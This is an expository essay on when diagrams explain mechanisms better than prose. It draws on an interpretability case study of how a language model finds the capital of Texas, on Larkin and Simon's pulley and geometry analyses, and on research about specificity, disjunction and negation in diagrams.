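# When Diagrams Explain Mechanisms Better Than Prose

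## What is being compared when a diagram is set against prose?

A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised interactions produce a behaviour. In the heart, for example, the chambers contract and relax while the valves stop blood from running backwards, and together they pump blood. People usually explain mechanisms in prose, diagrams or a mixture of the two, and since at least the 1980s researchers have studied how the form affects what a reader can do with the explanation. People who study how language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, work internally now face the same choice, because they publish the mechanisms they find as graphs with written commentary.

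In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly completed it with "Austin". It could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it may have memorised the ending from a nearly identical sentence in its training data. Both routes produce the same word, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one the model took.

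### What it takes to explain a mechanism

Philosophers of science have proposed many definitions of a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal, widely accepted one: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon. The phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism, and organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a mere collection of parts. A heart's weight is the sum of the weights of its pieces, but its pumping depends on where the valves sit and when each chamber contracts.

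Explaining a mechanism means naming its parts, saying which part acts on which, and showing how those links add up to the behaviour. A reliable regularity is not enough. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, give the example of a rule about cells: in the last phase of respiration, the ratio of oxygen molecules consumed to molecules of ATP produced (ATP is the molecule in which cells store energy) does not exceed 1:3. Even if the rule has no exceptions, a biologist may still wonder why it holds. It holds because the main ATP-forming process occurs three times in the sequence of reactions that ends in water. Correlation is not enough either. Blood flow increases while people perform a mental task, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that this does not mean the change in blood flow explains the performance.

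Bechtel and Abrahamsen also point out that people explain a mechanism by using representations of it, since the mechanism does not explain anything by itself. Hearts, for example, pumped blood long before anyone knew how. The comparison of diagrams and prose depends on this point, because one representation of a mechanism can serve a reader better than another even when both are accurate.

### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

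A language model predicts the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word), adds it to the text, and predicts again. It computes each prediction using many layers of simple numerical units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to use as the named parts of an explanation, even though they are the obvious choice. A common hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

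Researchers therefore look for *features*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure, often a direction, in the space of a model's internal activity. Its activation must predict the presence of a concept, and changing its activation must change the behaviour that goes with that concept. To find features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a more readable substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features. They labelled a feature by looking at passages that activate it, so a feature active on text about Texas is labelled "Texas". Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. A "say Austin" feature, for example, makes the word "Austin" more likely to come next.

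A *circuit* is the subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of research on circuits. In one, researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability, such as comparing numbers, across a collection of prompts. In the other, which includes the Dallas work, they follow the features that lead to a single answer on a single prompt. The main tool in the Dallas work is the *attribution graph*, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes as a causal graph of the steps behind one output. The nodes are mostly features active on the prompt, and the edges are estimates of how strongly each node directly influences another.

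Ameisen and colleagues report that even after they remove the less important nodes, these graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To manage this, researchers group features with similar roles into one node, called a *supernode*. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) worked with a graph of the Dallas prompt that had 1,182 features. The public version, curated by hand, used only 22 features, in five named groups.

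The simplified graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku pointed to the two-step route. "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph by intervening in the model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "Texas" features stayed largely unchanged but "say Austin" weakened. This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, but it does not rule out the shortcut, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two routes operate side by side.

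The pattern also appears in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 prompts of the same form for it and found a group of features for the intermediate state or country for 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely. But the Dallas example is clearer than most. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

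### Kinds of diagram and kinds of prose

"Diagram" covers several kinds of figure that work differently. A pictorial diagram resembles its subject. In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's drawing of the heart, the left atrium sits above the left ventricle because it does so in the body, and the arrows show where the blood goes. A flow diagram uses position to show the order of steps, not physical location. Their second example is a feedback loop in metabolism in which one compound turns into pyruvate, pyruvate turns into acetyl-CoA, and surplus acetyl-CoA inhibits the enzyme that drives the first reaction. Solid arrows mark the reactions and a dotted arrow marks the inhibition.

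In a causal graph the nodes are parts or variables, and every arrow means direct causal influence. Philosophers disagree about what causal influence is, but on one widely used account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one thing causes another if, roughly, someone could change the second by intervening on the first. This account suits attribution graphs well because researchers test them by intervening. In a flow diagram, an arrow may instead mean "turns into", "moves to" or just "comes next". The kinds overlap in practice (the dotted arrow in the metabolic diagram is plainly causal). Printed diagrams of every kind are also static, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen stress, so the reader has to imagine the parts at work.

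A causal graph of the Dallas mechanism needs only four nodes. "Dallas" and "capital" are side by side at the bottom, "Texas" is above "Dallas", and "say Austin" is at the top. Arrows run from "Dallas" to "Texas", from "Texas" to "say Austin", and from "capital" to "say Austin". This graph omits the shortcut. It also omits the "say a capital" group, which Lindsey and colleagues drew between "capital" and "say Austin".

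The same mechanism takes two sentences of prose:

> The word "Dallas" activates the model's "Texas" features. These, together with features for "capital", activate "say Austin" features, which lead the model to output "Austin".

The graph and the two sentences match closely but not perfectly. The graph has no arrow between "capital" and "Texas", which in a causal graph means that neither directly influences the other. The two sentences don't rule out a direct influence. A fair comparison needs informationally equivalent versions, meaning that a reader could infer everything in either one from the other. Even then, the versions may not be computationally equivalent, because an inference that is quick from one may be slow from the other.

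There are also different kinds of prose. Expository prose describes something or explains how it works, usually in general terms, as the two sentences above do. Narrative prose relates particular events in order, typically with someone at the centre. *Processing of expository and narrative texts by low- and high-comprehending children* lists the differences as structure, causal coherence, vocabulary and the presence of a protagonist. A narrative about the Dallas circuit might follow the researchers as they first wondered whether the model had memorised the answer, then ran experiments suppressing one group of features after another. It could contain every fact in the expository version and still read very differently. An experiment that compares "text" with a diagram has therefore tested only one kind of text, and its result may not hold for the other.

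### What the experiments measure

Much of the theory in this area starts from working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while using it. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* cites two well-known estimates of its size, about seven units of information from the psychologist George Miller and about four from Nelson Cowan. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* (2018) defines *cognitive load* as the total working memory resources required to carry out a learning task.

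Part of the load is intrinsic to the content. *Evidence-based teaching* (2026) ties it to the number of elements a learner must hold in mind at once because each makes sense only in relation to the others. A long vocabulary list has low intrinsic load, since the learner can take the words one at a time, whereas a medical diagnosis has high intrinsic load. The rest, extraneous load, comes from the design of the material. The Dallas graph and the Dallas sentences describe the same few parts and links, so their intrinsic load should be about equal for any one reader, and a difference in how hard they are to follow would have to come from the design. Intrinsic load can differ a good deal between readers. Someone who has known since childhood that Austin is the capital of Texas handles that fact as a single unit, while someone who has never heard of Austin has more elements to hold in mind.

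Load is a proposed reason why one version might work better, but tests are needed to show whether it does. The two standard tests measure different things. A *retention test* measures what a reader remembers from an explanation, such as which features became active after "Dallas". A *transfer test*, according to *The Cambridge Handbook of Multimedia Learning*, requires learners to solve problems that the material did not explicitly cover. Here, that could mean predicting what the model would output if someone suppressed the "Dallas" features. Neither the four-node graph nor the two sentences contain the answer, so the reader has to work through the mechanism mentally. The psychologist Richard Mayer treats performance on transfer tests as the mark of meaningful learning, which he describes as selecting relevant material, organising it and integrating it with what one already knows (Mayer,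 2024). A reader can do well on a retention test by memorising labels, so transfer is the better measure of understanding.

Experimenters then need a way to say how much better one group did than another. A gap of one point means little without knowing how widely scores vary, so they divide the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from their average. The result is an *effect size*, usually Cohen's *d*. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, uses a pair of averages, 7.7 and 8.7, with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.82. Suppose these were transfer scores out of ten from two groups of equal size, the lower from people who read the prose and the higher from people who studied the graph. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of (0.95² + 0.82²) / 2, or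 about 0.89, and so

*d* = (8.7 − 7.7) / 0.89 ≈ 1.13.

The graph readers scored a little over one standard deviation higher. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen graph reader would outscore a randomly chosen prose reader about 79 per cent of the time. If the scores had been more scattered, with a standard deviation of 5 on a longer test, the same one-point gap would have given a *d* of only 0.2. Small samples tend to exaggerate *d*, so many researchers report a corrected version, Hedges' *g*. With ten people in each group, the 1.13 would shrink to 1.08.

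The statistician Jacob Cohen introduced the convention that a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and warns against applying them rigidly, because an intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates with a *d* of 0.1 would matter a great deal. It is better to compare an effect with others in the same literature and to ask what it would change in practice.

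The Dallas circuit provides a transfer question whose answer is already known. Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then went back to the original prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". An experimenter could take people who know their state capitals and show half of them only the four-node graph and the other half only the two sentences. Describing the intervention without its outcome and asking both groups to predict the model's answer would test which version lets readers make that prediction.

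## Why can a diagram be easier to use than text that says the same thing?

Suppose readers of the four-node Dallas graph predicted "Sacramento" more often than readers of the two sentences. If the two versions contained exactly the same information, the graph readers must have found the relevant facts more easily or had less trouble drawing conclusions from them. Larkin and Simon gave the best-known account of how this can happen in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). They modelled a problem solver as a computer program and compared how much it would have to do to solve the same problem from a list of statements and from a diagram.

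### Same information, different amounts of work

Two informationally equivalent versions are also *computationally equivalent* only if any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. Scaife and Rogers's *External Cognition* illustrates the difference with multiplication. "68 × 10" and "LXVIII × X" pose the same problem, and anyone who knows both kinds of numeral can convert one into the other, but people used to decimals find the Roman version much harder.

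Both terms come from Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978). One of its examples is a rectangle ABCD that is twice as wide as it is high, with a line EF joining the midpoints of the two long sides and a diagonal AC. The problem is to determine whether EF and AC cross inside the rectangle. A mathematician could prove from the axioms of geometry that they do. Someone else could use coordinates, with A at (0, 1), B at (2, 1), C at (2, 0) and D at (0, 0). Then EF is the line *x* = 1 and AC is the line *y* = 1 − *x*/2, so they meet at (1, ½), which is inside. A third person could draw the figure and look. All three methods start from the same information, but Simon judged that most people would find the proof hardest and the drawing easiest.

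Informational equivalence is a demanding standard because each representation must be enough to reconstruct the other. A line drawing of a transparent cube is ambiguous, since either of two faces can look like the front. A description that specifies the front face is enough to reconstruct the drawing, but the drawing doesn't show which face the description specified, so the two are not equivalent. Likewise, the Dallas sentences are not enough to reconstruct the Dallas graph.

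Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, traces these ideas to a dispute in the 1970s about whether the mind stores images or only something more like descriptions. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional objects and asked whether one object was a rotated version of the other. The time people took to answer "yes" rose in proportion to the angle of rotation, as if they were turning a picture in their heads at a steady speed. Simon wanted to settle the dispute by defining a form of representation by which operations are fast on it, because psychologists can measure speed. He later applied this idea to diagrams on paper. He admitted that he and Larkin had "fudged a bit" by presenting their 1987 argument as one about paper diagrams when he was still thinking about mental pictures.

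This background helps explain why Larkin and Simon, unusually, define a representation as more than the marks on the page. For them, it consists of data and the operations that someone can perform on them. The data are the facts of the problem, set out on paper. The operations are rules in the reader's memory, of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The reader also needs a way to direct attention, since nobody can take in a whole page at once. The same page can therefore work well for one person and badly for another.

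They define the two formats by how the data are arranged. In a sentential representation, the elements form a single sequence, so each is next to only the ones immediately before and after it. In a diagrammatic representation, each element has a location in a plane. Several elements can share a location, and a location can have any number of neighbours. By this definition, a diagram doesn't have to look like its subject.

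### Search, recognition and inference

To reach a conclusion, a reader has to find the relevant facts, recognise that they meet the conditions of a rule, and then apply the rule. Larkin and Simon call these steps search, recognition and inference.

In a plain list, the facts needed to apply a rule may be far apart. The reader has to go down the list to find each one, so the search takes more work as the list gets longer. A diagram usually puts the facts about one object in one place, and a reader who has found that place doesn't need to look through the rest.

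Readers recognize a feature more easily when the page shows it outright than when they have to work it out. A table of *x* and *y* coordinates and a plotted curve can contain the same points, but a peak or a sudden jump is obvious only on the curve. A reader of the table has to compare numbers to find either one.

Larkin and Simon expected diagrams and text to differ much less in inference. Once readers have found two ropes that pull up on the same weight and know the tension in each, they only have to add two numbers, and the addition is the same whether the numbers came from a sentence or a drawing. Some inference rules are more powerful than others in either format. Larkin and Simon describe a logic program whose only rule is "if A is true, and A implies B, conclude B". That program must find a stored statement that *xy* implies *yx* before it can swap the order of *x* and *y*. A program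 with the swap built in as a rule does it immediately. Experts have many such built-in rules. A strong chess player sees an open file, a line of empty squares running towards the opponent's side, where a beginner sees only individual empty squares.

### The pulley problem

Their first worked example has two weights, three pulleys and some ropes. Weight 1 hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end of that rope helps to hold up weight 2. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B, then under pulley C, and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C also helps to hold up weight 2. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, there is no friction, and nothing moves. The problem is to find how heavy weight 2 is compared with weight 1.

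The physics is simple, since the tension is the same all along a rope and the forces on anything at rest cancel out. The hard part is keeping track of which rope goes where, as almost anyone reading the last paragraph will notice. Larkin and Simon report that everyone they had seen attempt the problem made a sketch.

They turned the text into a list of 25 elements, each a short statement such as "this is a rope" or "weight 1 hangs from this rope". The solution takes seven steps. In the table, *p* and *q* are the two sides of the rope over pulley A, and *x*, *y* and *z* are successive stretches of the rope that passes pulleys B and C. The short rope *s* connects pulley C to weight 2. Weight 1 has the value 1.

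| Step | Conclusion | Elements examined in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weight 1 hangs from *p* and no other rope, so the tension in *p* is 1 | 25 |
| 2 | *p* and *q* pass over the same pulley, so the tension in *q* is 1 | 7 |
| 3 | *x* holds up pulley A, so the tension in *x* is 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 |
| 4 | *x* and *y* pass over the same pulley, so the tension in *y* is 2 | 19 |
| 5 | *y* and *z* pass under the same pulley, so the tension in *z* is 2 | 14 |
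| 6 | *y* and *z* hold up pulley C, and *s* hangs from it, so the tension in *s* is 2 + 2 = 4 | 22 |
| 7 | *q* and *s* hold up weight 2 and no other rope does, so weight 2 is 1 + 4 = 5 | 31 |

Weight 2 is five times as heavy as weight 1, and the program has examined 138 elements to find this out.

That total depends on assumptions about how the program searches the list. It starts at the top and has no index. After each conclusion, its position stays at the beginning of the last sentence that supplied a relevant fact. In the next search, it checks newly derived values first, starting with the most recent. Whenever a rule requires something to be absent, the program checks every element.

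The last assumption accounts for a large part of the total. Steps 1 and 7 apply only if no other rope is holding the weight, so both need a full scan. Step 1 scans the 25 original elements, and step 7 scans 31 because the program has added six derived values by then. Together, these steps contribute 56 of the 138. Putting the statements in a better order could reduce the other 82, but no ordering would remove the 56 under these assumptions.

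In the diagrammatic version, every object has a location. The program has instant access to everything at its current location and can move from there to any connected location. It starts at weight 1, moves to *p*, crosses pulley A to *q*, goes up to *x*, and follows the ropes to weight 2. It never has more than two neighbouring locations to choose between. At three places it might try a rule too early, for example by trying to calculate weight 2 before it has the tension in *s*, but these attempts fail at once because a value is missing. The program no longer has to check separately for other ropes attached to weight 2, because they would be at the same location.

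The drawing also removes the need for most labels. In the list, only the name "*q*" connects the statement about pulley A with the statement about weight 2. In the drawing, one line touches both, so the reader doesn't need a name for it.

Larkin and Simon don't give a matching total for the diagram. They assume that moving attention to a neighbouring location is easy, and conclude that essentially all the work lies in the seven inferences and the brief moves between them. The comparison therefore shows where the diagram reduces the work, but it doesn't predict the ratio between people's solution times with the text and with the diagram.

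### The geometry problem

Larkin and Simon's second example is a geometry problem whose text, unlike that of the pulley problem, doesn't name every object the solver needs. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and also cross each other between the parallels. One of the crossing lines cuts in half the part of the other that lies between the parallels. The task is to prove that the two triangles in the figure are congruent, meaning they have the same shape and size.

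The two triangles are congruent because two angles and the side between them in one triangle match those in the other. The sides are equal because they are the two halves of the bisected segment. One pair of angles is equal because they are opposite each other where the lines cross. The other pair is equal because they are the "alternate interior" angles that the bisected segment makes with the two parallels.

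But the description of the lines contains no triangles and no angles. A single line that crosses two parallels creates eight angles, and a reader who has only the text must work out that they exist and which of them are alternate interior angles. A reader who draws the three lines gets all eight without trying. Researchers now call a conclusion that appears merely because someone drew the premises a *free ride*. (Drawing also has a cost, *specificity*, because the lines on the page must cross at some particular angle even though the problem leaves the angle open.)

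Before a program could use the theorems, Larkin and Simon had to give it these missing objects. The version they ran began with 15 elements and took 41 steps to add 78 more, such as the points, segments, angles and triangles that any educated person would notice in the drawing. The geometrical reasoning took only five steps and added ten elements. About nine-tenths of the steps therefore made explicit what a drawing shows. They argue that the human eye does this work at "essentially zero cost", and they regard this difference in recognition as the diagram's main advantage here.

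A diagram also reduces the amount of searching. In a simplified version of the list, with 48 elements, finding a particular element takes an average of 24 tests. A typical geometry rule has about ten conditions, so matching them one at a time takes about 240 tests. In the diagram, those ten elements fall into one or two groups, each at a single location. If the reader has to search blindly for each group but finds all its elements together, the search takes 24 or 48 tests, five to ten times fewer.

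The rule about triangles fits this scheme less well, because a triangle has three corners and its parts do not all share one point. But Larkin and Simon consider their estimate conservative. Someone who has found one of a pair of alternate interior angles knows that the other is at the opposite end of the same crossing line, so they don't have to search the whole diagram for it.

### Diagrams of things that have no shape

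Larkin and Simon considered whether drawings of pulleys and triangles help only because these subjects are spatial and the drawings resemble them. They looked at three "artificial" diagrams, in which positions on the page do not correspond to positions in the world.

One example is the economist's graph of supply and demand, in which the price settles where the two curves cross. A tax of *k* dollars on each unit moves the supply curve up by *k*, and readers can see from the new crossing point that the price rises by less than *k* and that people buy less. Another example is the free-body diagram in physics, where arrows show all the forces on one object. If the arrow to the right is longer than the arrows to the left combined, the object accelerates to the right. The last example is an energy-level diagram, which shows the possible energies of a hydrogen atom in a magnetic field as lines.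 The gap between two lines is the energy that the atom releases when it drops from the higher one to the lower.

In each case, the facts that a reader needs together are close together on the page, and visible features such as a slope or the length of an arrow stand for something important. Larkin and Simon didn't count operations for these diagrams, so the evidence is weaker than for the pulleys. It is still relevant to causal graphs, which are artificial in the same way. The "Texas" features are not physically above the "Dallas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so if the graph helps, it must be because of how it groups and connects information.

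Suppose a mechanism has 40 causal links, written as 40 sentences of the form "A activates B" in no particular order. To find every direct cause of one part, P, a reader must go through all 40 sentences, because any unread sentence might name another cause. With a drawn graph, the reader finds P and looks at the arrows that end there.

The difference grows if the reader wants to go back another step. Suppose P has three causes and each of those has two causes of its own. A reader who looks up the three separately needs another 120 sentence readings, while one who can keep all three in mind needs 40. A reader using the graph follows six more arrows.

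Better-organized text would narrow the gap. If the writer groups the sentences by effect, the reader can find all the causes of P in one place. But a reader who wants to know what P activates must search the whole text, because those sentences are spread over several groups. The writer could add a second list grouped by cause, but would then have to state every link twice. In a diagram, each arrow touches both of the parts it connects, so the reader can find a part's causes and effects in the same drawing. This works only if the reader can follow the arrows. Even forty arrows can tangle if the layout is poor, and attribution graphs often have tens of thousands.

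### How well the argument holds up

Larkin and Simon analysed a model of a problem solver rather than testing people, who skim, remember roughly where they saw something, and make sketches. They deliberately excluded sketching from the model, because a solver who turns the text into a drawing is no longer using the text. This keeps the comparison clean, but it probably exaggerates the disadvantage of prose for readers who can sketch.

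Other researchers have since tried the pulley problem on people. Cheng (2016), in *What Constitutes An Effective Representation?*, reports a six-fold benefit for diagrams over sentences. It is less clear why the diagrams helped. Participants in the same experiment who worked from a table did no better overall than those who worked from sentences, even though a table also gives each fact a location. The diagram's proportional advantage also didn't increase as the problem became more complex, which would be expected if the main benefit were avoiding a search through a longer list. The diagram may also have helped people see a route to the answer and plan their steps. Cheng now treats indexing by location as only one of 19 criteria for an effective representation. Others include having a single symbol for each concept and using distinctive shapes that readers can recognise at once.

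A different objection is that location is only one way to index information. Waszek imagines a university that keeps its student files on paper, in order of student number. Finding a file by number is quick however many students there are, but finding one by name may mean going through every file, so the time grows in proportion to the number of students. The archivists could re-sort the files alphabetically, or leave them in place and write an index that gives the number for each name. Either way, staff who asked for a file by name would get it quickly and couldn't tell which method the archivists had used.

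A text could have such an index too. If an entry for weight 2 listed its two ropes, and readers could trust the list to be complete, they could skip the full scan in step 7. Waszek concludes that the "diagram" in Larkin and Simon's pulley model is just a way of storing data that makes it quick to get from each part to the parts connected to it. A table could do the same. A drawing on paper also lets readers spot a symmetry or find the lowest weight, uses that the model leaves out. On this view, the theory compares ways of using representations and cannot rank diagrams and sentences in general.

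This is a strong objection to the argument about search, and a writer can act on it by organising a text well. It is weaker against the argument about recognition, because an index can list only objects that somebody has already identified, and nobody has yet identified the triangles in the geometry text.

However, the argument about recognition has its own weakness, because it assumes that seeing takes almost no effort. The geometry program builds angles by a laborious process that does not model how a person picks them out in a drawing. Larkin and Simon then suppose that a human viewer would get the same result easily. Waszek remarks that this "might look like cheating", though it is reasonable if the aim is only to describe what a person gets from looking at the drawing, and not how.

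Scaife and Rogers think the main problem is that research rarely explains how diagrams help. They reviewed studies of diagrams, animations and virtual reality, and found many experiments on whether a graphic helped but few accounts of what happened in the viewer's mind. They praise Larkin and Simon for offering an explicit model, which most researchers had not. But the model leaves it unclear how people form an internal version of the diagram, and how much the diagram contributes compared with the viewer's own thinking. Scaife and Rogers also warn against the *resemblance fallacy*, the assumption that a picture on paper produces something with the same structure in the mind. They repeat an objection from the psychologists Kenneth Koedinger and John Anderson that reading a picture may seem easier than reasoning with symbols only because people have had much more practice at it. If so, part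 of the advantage comes from readers' experience and could shrink with training in symbolic reasoning.

The claim that inference is much the same in both formats is open to question. Scaife and Rogers discuss experiments by Malcolm Bauer and Philip Johnson-Laird on logic problems that require people to keep several alternative possibilities in mind. Bauer and Johnson-Laird's first diagrams, which represented the alternatives with arbitrary abstract symbols, did not help. But people were faster and more accurate with later diagrams, which showed an electrical circuit with switches or a jigsaw with missing pieces, than with sentences. Bauer and Johnson-Laird thought that people were imagining moving the switches or pieces, which would make the inference itself easier. Scaife and Rogers suspect that the new diagrams and instructions had turned the original problem into a simpler one. Under either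 explanation, putting the information into a diagram was not enough to help, since the abstract diagrams did that too.

The failure of the abstract version is consistent with Larkin and Simon's account. They stress that a diagram can group related facts but doesn't always do so, and that diagrams are of little use to people who don't know the rules for reading them. Free-body diagrams illustrate both points. For two connected railway cars, A and B, an expert draws a separate diagram for each car and includes every force on that car, since those are the forces that go into its equation. Beginners often draw the force that A exerts on B in the diagram for A. All the right arrows are there, but anyone who writes the equation for B from its diagram will leave out that force.

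## What can prose say that a diagram cannot?

A writer can state that one railway car pushes another without saying how strong the push is. In a free-body diagram, the arrow for the push must have some length, and readers take the length to mean strength. This is an example of *specificity*. A form of representation is specific when expressing one thing in it forces people to settle other details too. Specificity limits what people can express in a diagram, but the cognitive scientists Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander argue that it also makes diagrams easy to use.

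### How a limit can help

*A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995) claims that graphics limit abstraction, which makes them easier to process. An abstraction here is a statement that leaves details open. The word "triangle" applies to triangles with any angles, but a picture of a triangle has particular angles, as the philosopher George Berkeley noted in the eighteenth century.

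*Spatial Inclusion and Analogy for Set Membership* (Stenning and Oberlander, 1994) points out that a picture also settles whether two descriptions refer to the same thing. "A doctor came in and a woman sat down" leaves open whether the doctor was the woman, but an artist has to draw either one person or two. Drawing one spatial relation also means drawing others, since nobody can draw a lamp to the right of a chair without drawing the chair to the left of the lamp.

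These extra commitments can save the viewer work. A conclusion follows from a description only if it holds in every situation that fits the description, and a description with many open details fits many situations. A fully specific picture fits only one, so the viewer has only one to check. In *Implementing Logics in Diagrams* (1992), Stenning and Oberlander call a system of diagrams "primitively specific" if each of its diagrams fits exactly one state of affairs. Most real systems are looser, because people adopt conventions that let one drawing cover several cases. But Stenning and Oberlander expect a task to be substantially harder with diagrams if it requires an abstraction that the system lacks.

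### A table of printers

In *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off*, Shimojima (2002) uses a table of printers to show that the convenience and the limit have the same cause. Suppose someone knows that printer A has only functions F1 and F3, printer B only F3 and F4, and printer C only F1, F3 and F6. In the table, a circle means the printer has the function and a blank means it doesn't.

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 |
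|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ○ | | ○ | | | |
| B | | | ○ | ○ | | |
| C | ○ | | ○ | | | ○ |

The person filling in the table enters the facts about one printer at a time. The F2 column ends up empty, so anyone can see that no printer has F2 without inferring it from the three facts. This is a free ride. The full F3 column gives another by showing that every printer has F3.

Now suppose someone knows only that exactly two of the printers have F1. They cannot record this in the table without also showing which two, because each circle has to go in a particular printer's row. Every other cell must also be either filled or blank, so the table specifies whether each printer has each function.

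Both effects arise because each complete table matches exactly one complete situation. With 18 cells, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible tables, and the three facts about A, B and C rule out all but one. That table matches the situation cell by cell, so a pattern in it, such as an empty column, is also a fact about the printers. But the sentence "exactly two printers have F1" is true in 3 × 2¹⁵ = 98,304 situations, and a complete table can show only one of them.

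A looser convention would solve only part of the problem. If a blank meant "unknown", someone could record that B has F3 and leave everything else open. But an empty F2 column would no longer show that no printer has F2, so the free ride would be lost. "Exactly two" would still be impossible to enter, because it is a fact about the whole column, not any one cell. The simplest solution is to write "exactly two" under the column, which adds prose to the table.

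### Either one thing or another

"Exactly two printers have F1" means that A and B have it, or A and C do, or B and C do. Such statements, called disjunctions, are a standard example of what diagrams handle badly. In *How Diagrams can Improve Reasoning*, Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993) tested whether a better diagram could help.

One of their problems gives two facts about three people. The first is that Raphael is in Tacoma, Julia is in Atlanta, or both. The second is that Julia is in Atlanta, Paul is in Philadelphia, or both. The task is to work out what follows. Each person is either in the named city or not, which makes eight combinations, and five of them fit both facts.

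| Raphael in Tacoma | Julia in Atlanta | Paul in Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |

Julia is in Atlanta in the first four rows, and in the last row the other two people are both in their cities. So either Julia is in Atlanta, or Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia. People find this reasoning hard. Bauer and Johnson-Laird thought this was because people reason by imagining situations that fit the facts, and make mistakes when they have to keep several in mind.

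The diagrams in the first experiment showed people inside ovals that stood for cities, with a square box for "or both" and a crossed circle for "or, but not both". Participants drew correct conclusions 28 per cent of the time from the diagrams and 32 per cent from text. Bauer and Johnson-Laird concluded that the diagrams had not made the alternatives explicit enough. The box was an arbitrary symbol that readers had to decode, and nothing in the drawing showed that a person might be outside the oval.

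In the second experiment's diagrams, each person was a shape and each city was a slot that only the right shape would fit. Participants had to imagine completing a path across the figure by putting shapes into slots. Julia's shape looked like a barbell and filled two slots, because she appears in both facts. In the "but not both" problems, each shape had an attachment that blocked the other's slot. The participants were 48 Princeton undergraduates in four groups of 12. Two groups solved problems about people and places, one from text and one from diagrams, and the other two did the same with electrical switches and lights.

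This time the diagrams helped a great deal. Participants drew correct conclusions 74 per cent of the time from diagrams and 46 per cent of the time from text. They were also faster with diagrams, taking 99 seconds on average compared with 135. These times include wrong answers, because the text groups solved too few of the "or both" problems for a comparison of correct answers alone. The topic made no difference.

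Scores on the text problems also differed between the two experiments (32 and 46 per cent), so the redesign may not explain the whole rise from 28 to 74 per cent. The comparison within the second experiment is more reliable, and it counts against Larkin and Simon's view that inference is much the same in both formats, unless the new diagrams turned the problem into an easier one, as Scaife and Rogers suspect.

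The trouble with "or" therefore comes from a particular way of drawing, not from diagrams in general. A different design can sometimes remove it, but takes more work. Bauer and Johnson-Laird had to invent interlocking shapes for each problem and explain to participants how to read them, whereas a writer only has to add the word "or".

The history of set diagrams shows what happens when people keep adding such repairs. Suppose no whales are fish and some animals in a bay are whales. It follows that some animals in the bay are not fish. The eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler drew sets as circles, and he needed three drawings for an argument of this form, because the premises allow the circle for animals in the bay to lie apart from the circle for fish, overlap it or contain it.

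The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* describes the repairs that followed. John Venn began with circles that overlap in every possible way and shaded the regions known to be empty, which let him leave the other relations open. Charles Peirce later marked empty regions with an "o" and occupied ones with an "x", and joined marks with a line to mean "or". This let him express much more, but he admitted the result was very complex. Readers could no longer rely on the circles alone and had to decode the marks. In the 1990s, Sun-Joo Shin recovered some of the clarity by bringing back the shading. Shin kept Peirce's line between "x" marks, added a line between whole diagrams that also means "or", and proved that this system is as expressive as a simple branch of formal logic.

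### Absence and generality

Negation depends on convention in much the same way. A blank cell means "lacks this function" only because Shimojima's rules give it that meaning. A photograph of an empty platform could mean that the train is not coming, or it could simply show a platform. *Can Negation Be Depicted?* (2023) reports an analysis of captions people wrote for photographs and manga illustrations. Some captions contained negations, which suggests that people read certain images as negative. They probably do so when something they expect to see is missing.

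The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that sentences are better than diagrams for expressing complex negations. For example, "No printer with F3 lacks both F1 and F4" is true of the three printers above, but a reader would have to check the table row by row to see that. The table also can't express that fact without expressing others.

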